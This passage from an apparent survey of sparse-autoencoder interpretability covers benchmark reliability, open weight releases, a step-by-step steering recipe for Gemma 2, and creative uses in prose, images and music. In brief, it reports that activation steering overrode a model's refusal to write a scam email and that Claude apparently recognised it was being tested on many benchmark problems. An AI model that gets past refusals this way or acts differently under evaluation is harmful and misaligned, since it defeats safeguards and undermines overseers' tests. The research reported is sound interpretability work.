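Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, but a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. A model that constantly mentions the concept but never answers the question therefore scores zero.

Prompting steered the models best, followed by fine-tuning. The difference in means, the same subtraction of average activations that Anthropic had compared with its latents, was among the best methods for detecting concepts. Autoencoders were not competitive at either task, even though the concepts came from the autoencoders' own labels. A new method that learns one direction per concept from examples did well at both.

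Some of the failures may have been caused by the labels, which came from an automated pipeline. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) relabelled latents in Gemma 2 9B by matching them with the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". They discarded latents that seemed unlikely to affect the output, kept the 50 best matches and chose a separate steering strength for each. Steering with these latents came close to the benchmark's result for LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains only a small number of added weights, but prompting was still better.

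This shows that AxBench understated what the best latents can do. But Jørgensen and Hansen chose their concepts after finding which latents matched well, so their result doesn't show that an autoencoder will have a good latent for any given concept. Their method also requires labelled text, and one of the main attractions of autoencoders is that they can be trained without labels. Someone with the same labels could compute a difference in means instead, which doesn't need a dictionary.

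Successful steering doesn't prove that the model normally uses the direction. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues, which an activation made of two numbers can illustrate. The first number is +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", but no later part of the model uses it. The second is always 0, though changing it would change the output. Suppose we take a "yes" activation, (1, 0), and set its component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) to that of a "no" activation, (−1, 0). The result is (0, −1). The answer changes because the second number has changed, which never happens when the model runs normally.

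### SAEBench and the reliability of its scores

Researchers who design new autoencoders usually compare them with *SAEBench*. It includes tests of reconstruction, absorption and removing knowledge from a model, along with five broader measures of quality:

- Sparse probing measures how well one or a few latents classify text.
- Automated interpretation scores written labels, using a method based on EleutherAI's.
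- RAVEL tests whether changing latents can edit one fact and leave others alone. After a swap of latents between Paris and Tokyo, for example, the model should place Paris in Japan but still report that people there speak French.
- Spurious correlation removal starts with a deliberately biased classifier, such as one trained on data in which every doctor is male. It measures how much of the bias disappears when researchers switch off the latents for gender.
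- Targeted probe perturbation switches off the latents that matter most to a classifier for one profession, and checks that classifiers for other professions still work.

David Chanin, who led the absorption study and helped build the benchmark's absorption test, checked these broader measures in May 2026. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, first ran each test five times on the same autoencoder, changing only the random seed. The variation shows how large a difference between two single runs has to be before it means anything:

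| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, overall score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For targeted probe perturbation, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score. The 113-dataset version of sparse probing, based on Kantamneni and colleagues' study, is far steadier than the original five-dataset version. A single run of the original could not reliably detect a gap of 0.03, the difference between the fully trained and partly random autoencoders on text classification.

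Chanin then followed four autoencoders through training. When the tests switched off 500 latents, scores for spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation fell as training went on, as if training made the autoencoders worse. Chanin also built a perfect autoencoder for synthetic data with 16,384 known features, using those features directly. It scored below 11 of 35 ordinary autoencoders on spurious correlation removal. At the test's usual setting, targeted probe perturbation scores had essentially no correlation with how well an autoencoder had recovered the features. Sparse probing scores generally did correlate with recovery. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using the two faulty tests.

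The remaining tests can distinguish very different autoencoders but often not similar ones. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design from three random seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several other scores, a different variant came first with each seed. Many of the small improvements reported for new designs may therefore be due to chance. The audit is also limited, because Chanin used mostly one language model and could not check RAVEL or automated interpretation against known features.

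### Whether discovery is a different job

Kantamneni et al. and Wu et al. began with concepts that people had already named, so their results don't refute Tom McGrath's defence of autoencoders as a way to find something new. Absorption also does less harm in exploratory work, because a researcher who finds an unexpected latent has learned something even if the latent misses some cases.

Two latents surprised Kantamneni and colleagues. One seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences, but its activations often didn't match the labels in a well-known grammar dataset. The combined vote of three language models on 1,000 of the sentences differed from the labels 25% of the time. Another latent, which separated human from AI-written text in a different dataset, fired mainly on punctuation. The AI texts tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space.

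In both cases the researchers later found that ordinary logistic regression could reveal the same flaw. The results still modestly support the defence, because the latents led the researchers to look in the first place, and the single latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences.

The results from tests with random baselines are a greater problem for discovery. Partly random autoencoders also produced latents with appealing labels, such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals", so a researcher would need another experiment to confirm a discovery, as OpenAI did by steering with the persona latents. A discovery may also depend on the random seed, as EleutherAI found with its autoencoders.

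### Partial repairs

Another defence is that better training can fix the known faults. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues tried to reduce absorption by replacing 30% of the tokens in the training text with "..." (*Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, 2026). This breaks up words that usually appear together, so the autoencoder has less opportunity to merge their features. They applied the method to the Matryoshka design, which already reduces absorption.

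The absorption score, where higher means less absorption, rose from 90.8 to 94.6 with 20 active latents on Gemma 2 2B but fell from 99.0 to 97.3 with 80. On Kantamneni and colleagues' eight sets of unfamiliar text, classifiers built on the autoencoder improved by 2.4 percentage points for Gemma and 1.5 for a small Pythia model, but classifiers trained on the original activations still did better.

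Other evidence suggests slow progress. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found only a slight, statistically insignificant upward trend in classification performance. The Matryoshka design also did poorly in the synthetic test with rare features.

### The October 2026 survey

Lamsiyah and colleagues reviewed 138 studies and concluded that how useful autoencoders are depends on the task, the alternatives, the labels available and how researchers choose and apply the latents. In one study of how Gemma 2 2B judges sentiment, an intervention improved the score by 37 points with one prompt template but by only 3 with another. In a test of steering Llama 3.1 8B to answer in a chosen language, the difference-in-means method scored 84.5 on the original activations and 42.3 on autoencoder latents. But the two versions used different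 layers, so the autoencoder may not account for the whole gap.

The survey recommends starting with a well-tuned linear probe to detect a known concept. To control a model's output, it recommends trying directions taken straight from the activations before training a dictionary. Researchers with a specific hypothesis about a computation may do better with neurons or attention heads. The case for an autoencoder is stronger when researchers want a reusable vocabulary of fine-grained concepts for exploring a model or comparing it across many questions, or when someone has shown that an autoencoder is more precise or needs fewer resources.

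The evidence fits this advice, though support for exploration comes more from individual successes than from controlled comparisons. The survey also proposes testing several dictionaries with the same rules for choosing latents, and comparing them with directions taken directly from the activations using the same labels. This could show how much of Jørgensen and Hansen's improvement came from the autoencoder and how much from the labelled posts they used to pick its latents.

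## What outsiders can download, inspect and run

Nearly all the independent tests of sparse autoencoders used open models such as Gemma, Llama and Pythia, because testing an autoencoder on new text requires the weights of both the autoencoder and the language model. The autoencoder takes activation vectors as input, and only the language model can produce those vectors from the text.

The language model's weights matter more than the autoencoder's. Someone who had only OpenAI's GPT-4 autoencoder could compare the directions of its latents, but could not find out which latents fire on a new sentence. With a language model's weights, outsiders can train a new autoencoder themselves, as the researcher Andy Arditi has done for gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI did release. Neuronpedia hosts that set of autoencoders.

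### What each group has released

Two Chinese groups have also made large releases. In October 2024 the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University released 256 autoencoders for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They cover every layer and have about 32,000 or 128,000 latents each. *Llama Scope* (2024) also tested how well the autoencoders work on longer texts and on fine-tuned versions of the model.

Alibaba's Qwen team published autoencoders for seven of its models in 2026. *Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions for every layer of each model, 544 autoencoders in total.

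In the table, "yes" under steering means that outsiders can get both sets of weights and steer the model on their own computers.

| Release | Autoencoder weights | Language model weights | Code | Where to browse latents | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-2 small (June 2024) | Yes | Yes | Training, loading and viewer | OpenAI's viewer, Neuronpedia | Yes |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 (June 2024) | No | No | Same training code | OpenAI's viewer | No |
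| Anthropic, Claude 3 Sonnet (May 2024) | No | No | No | Selected latents only | One latent, for 24 hours |
| Anthropic and its fellows, open models (2025–2026) | Yes | Yes | Training and circuit tracing | Neuronpedia | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, Gemma 2 and 3 (August 2024, December 2025) | Yes | Yes | Works with SAELens | Neuronpedia | Yes |
| EleutherAI, Llama and Pythia (by 2025) | Yes | Yes | Training and labelling | Neuronpedia (Llama) | Yes |
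| Goodfire, two Llama models (January 2025) | Yes | Yes | Example notebooks | Neuronpedia (70B model) | Yes |
| OpenMOSS, Llama 3.1 8B (October 2024) | Yes | Yes | Training, analysis and viewer | Neuronpedia | Yes |
| Qwen team, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 (May 2026) | Yes | Yes | Reading latents, local demo | Neuronpedia (three models) | Yes |

OpenAI's code has the MIT licence and OpenMOSS's *Llama-Scope* page lists Apache 2.0, both of which allow commercial use. The Qwen team wrote its own licence. A notice from Qwen forbids using interpretability tools to "interfere with model capabilities" for anything other than scientific research, and gives the project's owner the final say on what that means. Read literally, this might prohibit a company from steering a Qwen model in its product, although the Qwen paper presents the autoencoders as tools for developers.

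Some of the code is also better maintained than the rest. In March 2025, a listing of OpenAI's *Sparse autoencoders* (2024), the repository for its GPT-2 release, showed no code updates since July 2024. The Fudan team has kept developing its own library, OpenMOSS's *Llamascopium*, which now trains transcoders and crosscoders as well as autoencoders and has news entries up to February 2026.

Labs have adopted each other's published training methods even when the weights were not available. Goodfire started from a recipe in one of Anthropic's 2024 updates, EleutherAI roughly followed OpenAI's, and the Qwen team used OpenAI's remedy for dead latents, including its coefficient of 1/32.

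### OpenAI's GPT-2 download and GPT-4 viewer

OpenAI released everything an outsider needs to repeat its measurements on GPT-2 small. The autoencoders cover five points in each layer, including the residual stream and the feed-forward neurons. A short example in the repository loads one autoencoder, runs a sentence through GPT-2 and calculates the reconstruction error.

For GPT-4, OpenAI released only a viewer that shows passages on which each latent activates. Readers can judge whether a label fits those passages but cannot test the latent on other text. For example, OpenAI described the first latent it presented as responding to flawed things, especially people. Four of the five passages it printed fit that description well. The other is about the perfection of an image ("Not the slightest blurring"), so the latent might respond to talk of perfection in general. Only OpenAI can run the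 few test sentences, about flawless diamonds for instance, that would probably settle the question.

Nor can anyone outside OpenAI check its estimate of how much the reconstruction harms GPT-4, or find out which abilities suffer most.

### Anthropic's closed dictionaries and open tools

Anthropic has never released its dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, but it has since published tools for other developers' models. In May 2025 two of its research fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, led the release of a library for drawing attribution graphs. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), users can trace a prompt through a supported model, share the graph, and change the value of a latent to test whether the graph's explanation holds. The team had tried the library on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Its Gemma graphs use transcoders from Google DeepMind's Gemma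 Scope.

A year later, Anthropic published *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), with training code and trained versions for several open models. Neuronpedia runs two of them, for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, so that visitors without large computers can use them (Lin and Chanin, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). Each user may normally make 120 requests an hour, of up to 16 tokens each. At that rate, describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation would take more than five hours.

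### SAELens and Neuronpedia

Each group stores its autoencoders differently, so without shared tools a researcher comparing them would spend much of the time converting files. SAELens (Bloom, Tigges and colleagues, 2024) is a free library for training, loading and analysing autoencoders. Its code has 58 contributors. David Chanin, who led the study of feature absorption, is one of its developers.

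SAELens keeps a list of public autoencoders that users can load by name. Its *qwen3.5-27b* page, for example, lists 128 autoencoders with 81,920 latents each, covering all 64 layers of that model at two levels of sparsity. SAELens also works with other language models if the user can extract their activations. *SAEBench* provides more than 200 open autoencoders of seven types for comparing designs.

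Neuronpedia is the main place to look up what a latent responds to. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created it in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 small, using data and code from OpenAI's Superalignment team. Lin (2025), in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, recalls that it was once a role-playing game in which players wrote explanations of neurons. Players submitted more than 10,000 explanations, and half scored higher than GPT-4's. In early 2024 Lin dropped the game and focused on tools for researchers.

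Decode, a research organisation, collects donations for both SAELens and Neuronpedia. Open Philanthropy, the Long Term Future Fund, Manifund and Anthropic, among others, also back Neuronpedia. The public site hosts none of Anthropic's Claude dictionaries.

In March 2025 Lin publicly released Neuronpedia's code and about four terabytes of data so that researchers could run private copies with their own models. The site covered 11 models then. In late 2026 it listed 40, but no closed models such as Claude or GPT-4. Individual researchers supplied many of the newer autoencoders, including Chanin's for Gemma 4 and Adam Karvonen's for Qwen3. Visitors can search more than 50 million latents and other directions by description.

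Visitors can sometimes browse far fewer autoencoders online than they can download. Of the 544 Qwen autoencoders, Lin and Chanin listed only three on Neuronpedia, each for a middle layer of one model. Visitors to the site's *Qwen Scope* page also can't type in a sentence and search for the latents it activates, as they can for some other releases.

By late 2026 Neuronpedia had expanded well beyond autoencoders. Its blog, *The Residual Stream*, announced a collection of more than 36,000 attention heads in June and Anthropic's Jacobian lens in July. In November the site added a new release of GPT-2 small's feed-forward neurons, the units it had started with, according to its *GPT2-Small* page.

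Lin and Chanin have also tried giving a latent's direction to a natural language autoencoder, which normally describes whole activations. The resulting text sometimes matched the passages that activated the latent. The method could provide cheaper labels, but they called their test "super unscientific" and did not know why it worked.

### Steering Gemma 2 from a desk

An outsider can now repeat the basic Golden Gate Bridge experiment on an open model. SAELens' *Usage Guide* covers most of the code. A small version uses Gemma 2 2B and a Gemma Scope autoencoder with about 16,000 latents. The autoencoder takes up about 300 megabytes at four bytes per number.

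1. Load the model and the autoencoder for layer 12. The guide warns against SAELens' ordinary function for loading the model, because it processes the activations in a way that may break the autoencoder.
2. Run a sentence such as "The capital of France is" and record the residual stream at layer 12. This gives 2,304 numbers for each token.
3. Encode those numbers. The result is about 16,000 values per token, nearly all of them zero. List the ten largest at the last token.
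4. Look up these latents on Neuronpedia, read the passages that activate them and choose one. Then run new sentences, including near misses, to check that its label is right.
5. Take the latent's decoder direction d and choose a strength α. While the model writes, replace each activation h at layer 12 with

h′ = h + αd

A positive α strengthens the concept and a negative one suppresses it. Anthropic's clamping is the same step, with α adjusted at every token.

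Deng and colleagues on the Qwen team used the same formula to fix a faulty answer, in which a Qwen3 model had mixed Chinese into its reply to an English prompt. They ranked the latents by their activation on that reply and found that number 6159, a latent for Chinese, was very active. When they suppressed it, the model answered entirely in English. This is a single case that the team chose, but anyone can download the weights and look for cases where the fix fails.

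A common mistake when changing one latent is to replace the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, because the reconstruction error may also change the model's behaviour. SAELens has a setting that adds this error back.

The experiment still needs two controls, both easy to run once the model is on the researcher's computer. Adding a random direction at the same strength would show how much of the change comes from disturbing the model at all. Giving the model a plain instruction instead would show whether steering has any advantage over prompting.

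Visitors to Neuronpedia can also steer some models in a browser, choosing the latent, the strength and the random seed. Bigger models need more hardware. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a single dictionary of 131,072 latents takes up about 2 gigabytes, and the set for all 48 layers takes up about 100 gigabytes.

### Where the same experiment stops

Outsiders cannot load Claude or GPT-4. A paying customer can send text and read the reply but does not receive the model's activations, and so cannot encode them or add a direction to them. With the GPT-4 viewer, outsiders can do part of the fourth step, reading the passages, but cannot run the tests on new sentences.

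Golden Gate Claude was a partial exception. Anyone could talk to it, but Anthropic had chosen the latent and the steering strength, so users could not compare the latent's effect with that of a random direction. It still showed that a company can let the public try a steered model while keeping the weights private. Neuronpedia already gives users much more control over open models on its servers, and an AI company could give approved researchers the same control over its private models.

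### Reasons for holding back

OpenAI gave no reason in its announcement for withholding the GPT-4 autoencoder, and Anthropic did not explain why it released natural language autoencoders for other developers' models but not for Claude. Any account of their motives is therefore partly guesswork, though other statements and experiments suggest possible concerns.

One concern is misuse, since steering can override a model's refusal, as it did when Claude wrote a scam email. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that interpretability research still lacks sufficient safeguards against misuse, but they released their autoencoders and relied on the licence to forbid harmful uses. The extra risk is probably small for an open model, because anyone with the weights can also fine-tune it to comply. The risk would be greater if a company let the public steer its best closed model.

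If a company released an autoencoder without its language model, outsiders could not use it to steer the model. They could still learn the width of the model's residual stream, because each decoder column has one number for every dimension. A company that keeps its model's design secret might not want to disclose that width.

Commercial value is another possible reason. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* says the money would help develop Ember with customers. But Goodfire had already given away the autoencoders behind Ember, saying it wanted to speed up research. Its example notebooks used Ember's programming interface, so the release also introduced researchers to the paid product.

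Anthropic calls natural language autoencoders expensive, and someone has to pay when outsiders use them on a public server. This cost explains some limits on access, but not why a company would keep finished weights private.

### What replication can and cannot settle

In instagraham's discussion thread *Natural Language Autoencoders*, one commenter welcomed Anthropic's release as "huge news", while another complained that it covered only other companies' models, which were already open.

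The complaint matters because many of Anthropic's most important findings concern Claude itself. The company reported that its descriptions showed Claude recognising a test on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. Outsiders cannot check the 26% figure, but they can use the public version for Llama 3.3 70B to look for the same pattern in that model and to measure how often the method wrongly describes a model as suspecting a test.

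Access to models has already changed what researchers believe about autoencoders. Kantamneni et al. and Korznikov et al. could run their critical tests because Google had released the Gemma 2 models. The critic who looked for the same safety-related latents in two of Anthropic's dictionaries could search only published lists.

*Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* is the best example of replication on open models. It studied Llama and Qwen using autoencoders trained on 500 million activations, less than 0.5% of the number OpenAI had used for GPT-4o. To test many latents without generating and grading full answers, the project wrote 32 questions with one good and one bad option, such as whether to return a lost wallet containing $500. It then steered with each latent and measured the change in the probability of the bad option. The latents with the largest effects were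 mainly in layers 7 to 11 of Llama and layers 11 to 15 of Qwen.

The project released its code and autoencoders, and in September 2025 Neuronpedia added a page where visitors could steer with the persona latents. Such replications support OpenAI's general explanation, but experiments on Llama and Qwen don't test its claims about particular latents in GPT-4o, so they might never reveal a mistake about what the toxic persona latent does.

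## Safety aims and the place of creative quality

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind built autoencoders to make AI systems safer and more reliable, and did not present better writing, images or music as a goal. Goodfire did include creative work among its aims. Anyone who downloads an autoencoder can choose their own use for it, and some researchers have used theirs to edit pictures or steer music.

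### What the groups said they wanted

After Anthropic's one-layer experiment, Templeton and colleagues worried that the method might not work on leading models and so could not "practically contribute to AI safety". Anthropic therefore made larger autoencoders a priority. OpenAI pointed out that engineers can assess a car's safety from the specifications of its parts, but that a neural network has no comparable list of parts. OpenAI hoped autoencoders would help supply one and eventually allow "strong assurances" about how powerful models behave.

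Google DeepMind's aims for Gemma Scope included fixing hallucinations and preventing deception. Fixing hallucinations would also make a product better, so safety and quality aims overlap. EleutherAI mainly wanted to let people outside a few companies study large models.

Goodfire had the broadest aims. Its *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents*, which introduced an image tool in 2025, lists scientific discovery, safety for business customers and "unlocking new forms of creative expression". New ways to make pictures may be valuable even if the pictures are no better.

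These differences are partly explained by who does the work and who funds it. OpenAI's GPT-4 autoencoder came from its Superalignment team, and two of Neuronpedia's backers, Open Philanthropy and the Long Term Future Fund, pay for research on AI risk. Goodfire needs customers, so it has a reason to show that its tools work in several industries. But OpenAI and Anthropic also sell models that people use for writing, and their published aims don't show whether their product teams use autoencoders privately.

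### Why good prose is hard to score

In Google DeepMind's test of harmful requests, every prompt had a label, so the researchers could count a classifier's mistakes. Deception is harder to label, because nobody can look up what a model intended. Researchers have partly avoided this problem by training models to have a known fault or hidden goal. There is no equivalent way to check whether prose is good, and a sentence that suits one story may spoil another.

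Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026), at the fiction company Pageshift Entertainment, faced this problem in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*. They write that writing quality is "not directly verifiable" and that language models cannot reliably tell good writing from bad, so they used seven narrower tests of a book's first chapter, such as whether an important mystery remains open at the end. A language model extracts the relevant facts, and fixed rules determine whether the chapter passes.

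The company improved the writing of a 14-billion-parameter model by fine-tuning it on about 6,000 public-domain books. Each book came with a machine-written request and plan, so the model learned to write a plan from the request and then the author's text. On 360 new requests, the fine-tuned model beat GPT-5.5 on all seven tests and Claude Opus 4.8 on four. It left a mystery open in 32.2% of first chapters, compared with less than 8% for each of the other two models. These are real differences in storytelling, but the tests don't measure rhythm, humour or whether readers would want to continue.

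Training has an advantage here because nobody has to name what makes a passage good. A finished novel provides thousands of examples of when to explain something and when not to. A written prompt can also specify several things at once, such as a dry tone with only one joke. Steering with a latent usually adds the same direction at every token, whether or not it suits the sentence.

Zierstek and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 82,944 latents, but only to study the finished model. They found six recurring patterns that seemed to be involved in writing books. To test one, they removed it and measured the change in the model's preference between two possible next words, such as "conflict" and "peace". Removing the strongest pattern, for high-stakes conflict, lowered the expected word's score relative to the alternative by 0.847 on average, which cuts its relative odds by more than half.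 A latent for uncanny secrets supported the expected word in only 44% of cases.

Some latents therefore affect what a story is about. The test can't show whether they make it better, since a story can have too much conflict.

### Turning up the sarcasm

Anthropic and OpenAI both found latents for sarcasm, a useful example because an increase in sarcasm is easy to recognise and not always welcome. Suppose someone asks a model to review a kettle that takes nine minutes to boil, and steers the model with a sarcasm latent at increasing strengths. The sentences below are invented, and the scores use AxBench's rule, the harmonic mean of marks out of 2 for concept, request and fluency.

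| Strength | Review | Concept | Request | Fluency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | "It works, but it takes nine minutes to boil." | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Low | "It boils in nine minutes, so order the tea now and have it delivered." | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| High | "Oh, wonderful, nine whole minutes. What a triumph. Bravo to everyone involved." | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Very high | "Oh great, sure, great, oh sure, great, great" | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

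The score penalizes the breakdown in the last row, but it ranks the third review above the second. Many readers would probably prefer the second, which makes only one joke. AxBench measures control over a concept, so this ranking isn't a fault in the benchmark. But a researcher who chose the steering strength with the highest score would get the most sarcastic fluent review, which might not be the best one.

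### What steering costs in fluency

The breakdown in the last row is a real risk. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) used autoencoder latents to make models less toxic and had GPT-4o mini rate the fluency of 250 outputs. With constant steering at a strength of 1.5 or more, nearly everything GPT-2 wrote was incoherent. Steering it only under certain conditions largely avoided this. Google's Gemma stayed about as fluent as before in most settings, so the loss of fluency depends heavily on the model and on how researchers steer it.

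Other experiments found a more gradual loss. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), which studied steering in general, found that text became more repetitive and less predictable to a language model as researchers steered more of its tokens. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) tested steering Llama and Gemma models to ask particular kinds of question. Stronger steering generally produced the intended kind more often but damaged fluency and format. For two kinds of question the damage began at lower strengths, possibly because the models rarely asked them unprompted. If that explanation is right, imposing an unusual literary style, which is often what a writer wants, could be especially damaging to the text.

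In *SAE-SSV* (2025), steering with autoencoder latents changed the sentiment or political slant of a text while keeping or increasing its variety of words. This shows that steering need not make language poorer, but not that the writing improved, because a list of random words would also score well for variety.

*CreativityNeuro* (2026) came closer to measuring creative quality, though it did not use autoencoders. It changed the weights of six language models and had people rate the models' answers to open-ended creative tasks. On one of these tasks, originality rose by an average of 0.40 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, an answer from a changed model would be rated more original than one from the original model in about 61% of random pairs. Steering the activations worked about as well as changing the weights on a word-association test (93.9 against 94.1), but its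 benefit did not reliably carry over to the tasks that people judged.

### Imitating a literary translator

The best test of autoencoders on literary style comes from translation, where researchers can compare a model's text with a particular person's. In *Steering Large Language Models for Machine Translation Personalization*, Scalena, Sarti and colleagues (2025) used novels in seven languages, each with two professional translations into English. They trained classifiers to tell the two translators and a machine apart, with an average accuracy of 86%. Two people who only had to separate human from machine translations of *Pinocchio* were right about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

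With no examples in the prompt, the classifiers judged that 8–10% of the models' translations matched the chosen translator. Adding 20 examples of that translator's work already raised the share to 24–32%. COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, stayed the same or rose slightly.

For the autoencoder method, the researchers ran the model on examples in the desired style and on contrasting ones, then strengthened the latents that were more active on the first set. Scalena and colleagues report that this matched the desired style better than the other methods, with no loss of translation quality. This is good evidence that latents can represent something as diffuse as a translator's style. But the result concerns imitation, since a classifier can recognise a translator by habits that readers barely notice, and a translation can keep its COMET score without being enjoyable to read.

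### Painting with latents

Image models have attracted more creative experiments, perhaps because anyone can see at once what a latent does. A forum post, *case study interpreting manipulating and controlling clip*, described the possibility of choosing visual concepts "like a palette or a digital synthesizer" instead of describing them in words.

In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on SDXL Turbo, a model that turns text into pictures in one to four steps. They used four of its transformer blocks and 1.5 million prompts. At these blocks, the model divides each picture into a 16 by 16 grid of patches, so a latent can be active in only part of the picture. The best autoencoders had 5,120 latents per block, with 160 active on each patch.

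To test the latents, the researchers generated two pictures from the same random noise and nearly identical prompts, such as a cute pig and a cute bunny. They located the animal in each picture, then moved some of the active latents from one picture into the other while the model was generating it. The result had features of both animals. They repeated this for nine kinds of edit, with 20 to 47 examples of each, and measured how far the picture had moved from the original and how well it matched the new description.

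For a given amount of change, latents matched the description better than neurons or direct activation steering in every category except deleting an object. In the example of a failed deletion, the object moved elsewhere. Direct activation steering was still highly effective. Neither measurement assesses whether the picture is attractive, so an unattractive picture of a bunny would score well if it looked enough like a bunny and the background stayed the same.

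Goodfire built its public tool, Paint With Ember, on one block of the same image model. Its autoencoder has 10,240 latents, which are often too narrow to help someone making a picture. No single latent represents a whole cat's head, for example, and painting with only the strongest produced an odd creature. The tool therefore groups latents that occur together in an image into larger concepts, usually between three and eight. A user can paint a concept onto the canvas, drag it elsewhere or change its mixture of latents. Painting a "fighting" latent between two animals makes them face each other and bare their teeth.

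The tool leaves style to a written prompt. Goodfire had tried letting users describe anything in the prompt, but the text and the painted concepts could conflict, and people enjoyed the tool more when the prompt covered only style. This is a sensible choice for a product, though it means the latents control only what is in the picture and where. Goodfire did not publish a comparison of the pictures' quality with ordinary prompting. It also had a research motive. People can judge an image quickly without specialist knowledge, so image models are convenient for testing interpretability tools.

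Later work on image models is more varied. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, 2025) studied how concepts arise as a picture forms. *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues, 2026) edited images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 without changing the prompt. *EraseSAE* (2026) extended autoencoders to video, but its purpose was to stop a model from generating unwanted concepts, which is closer to safety than to art.

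### Music that listeners can recognise

In *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models*, Singh, Cherep and Maes (2025) trained autoencoders on two sizes of MusicGen, using about 160,000 short clips. A single token of music lasts about 20 milliseconds, too short for a person to interpret, so they averaged each latent's activity over a whole clip. They discarded latents active in fewer than 1% or more than 25% of clips, which left 4,697 across all their autoencoders.

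Some of these had familiar names, such as taiko drums and baroque harpsichord. Others matched sounds that music theory has no settled term for, including a sentimental pop piano with the stiff rhythm of a computer-played score, which a search for known concepts would probably have missed.

The researchers then gave the larger model the prompt "Simple melody" and steered it with 1,071 latents, one at a time. Steering with 268 of them (25%) moved the music closer to the clips that most activated the latent, according to an automatic measure. The other three-quarters did not, even at full strength. In a listening test, ten people each heard ten sets of clips and chose which of three candidates best matched a target. They picked the clip steered with the latent 66 times out of 100, and picked the unsteered clip and the clip steered in a random direction 17 times each.

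The comparison with a random direction shows that listeners weren't just noticing that something had changed. However, the sets came from the 50 latents that had responded best to steering, so 66% is not the success rate for an ordinary latent. Listeners also judged resemblance, not whether they liked the music. In *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025) also aimed at control, in their case over pitch, timbre and loudness.

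### Proteins, galaxies and search

Many uses of the method have little to do with either safety or art. Singh and colleagues describe two projects that trained autoencoders on ESM-2, a language model for proteins, and found thousands of latents, many of which matched known biological concepts while others seemed to be new. Goodfire has studied Evo 2, a model of genomes, and works with Radical AI on materials science. *Insights on Galaxy Evolution from Interpretable Sparse Feature Networks* (2025) applied sparse features to astronomy, but built them into the network that analyses the images instead of training an autoencoder afterwards.

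Autoencoders can also help people compare language models. *BehaviorBox* (2025) trained one on representations of words in context, combined with the probabilities that language models gave those words, to find narrow kinds of text on which one model does better than another. *Steering dense music retrieval with open-vocabulary concept discovery* (2026) applies steering to music search.

These uses fit the argument in *Position* (2025) for using autoencoders to discover unknowns. A biologist who finds an unfamiliar latent in a protein model can form a hypothesis and test it in a laboratory, whereas a novelist who finds one for a kind of sentence still has to judge whether the sentence is good.

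### The missing reader tests

None of these autoencoder studies asked people whether steering had improved a poem, picture or song. It would not be difficult to have readers or listeners compare work from the same model with steering, with a written instruction and with neither, and choose the one they preferred without knowing which was which. For sarcasm, the researchers would also need to match the amount in each version, or readers might be choosing the more or less sarcastic text.

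Steering for safety could also affect creative writing. Zierstek and colleagues argue that fiction needs characters who lie and narrators who mislead, and that training for honesty and helpfulness discourages both. For example, if OpenAI suppressed its toxic persona latent in every context, the assistant might become safer but write dull villains. Testing such a safeguard on stories would show whether this happens.
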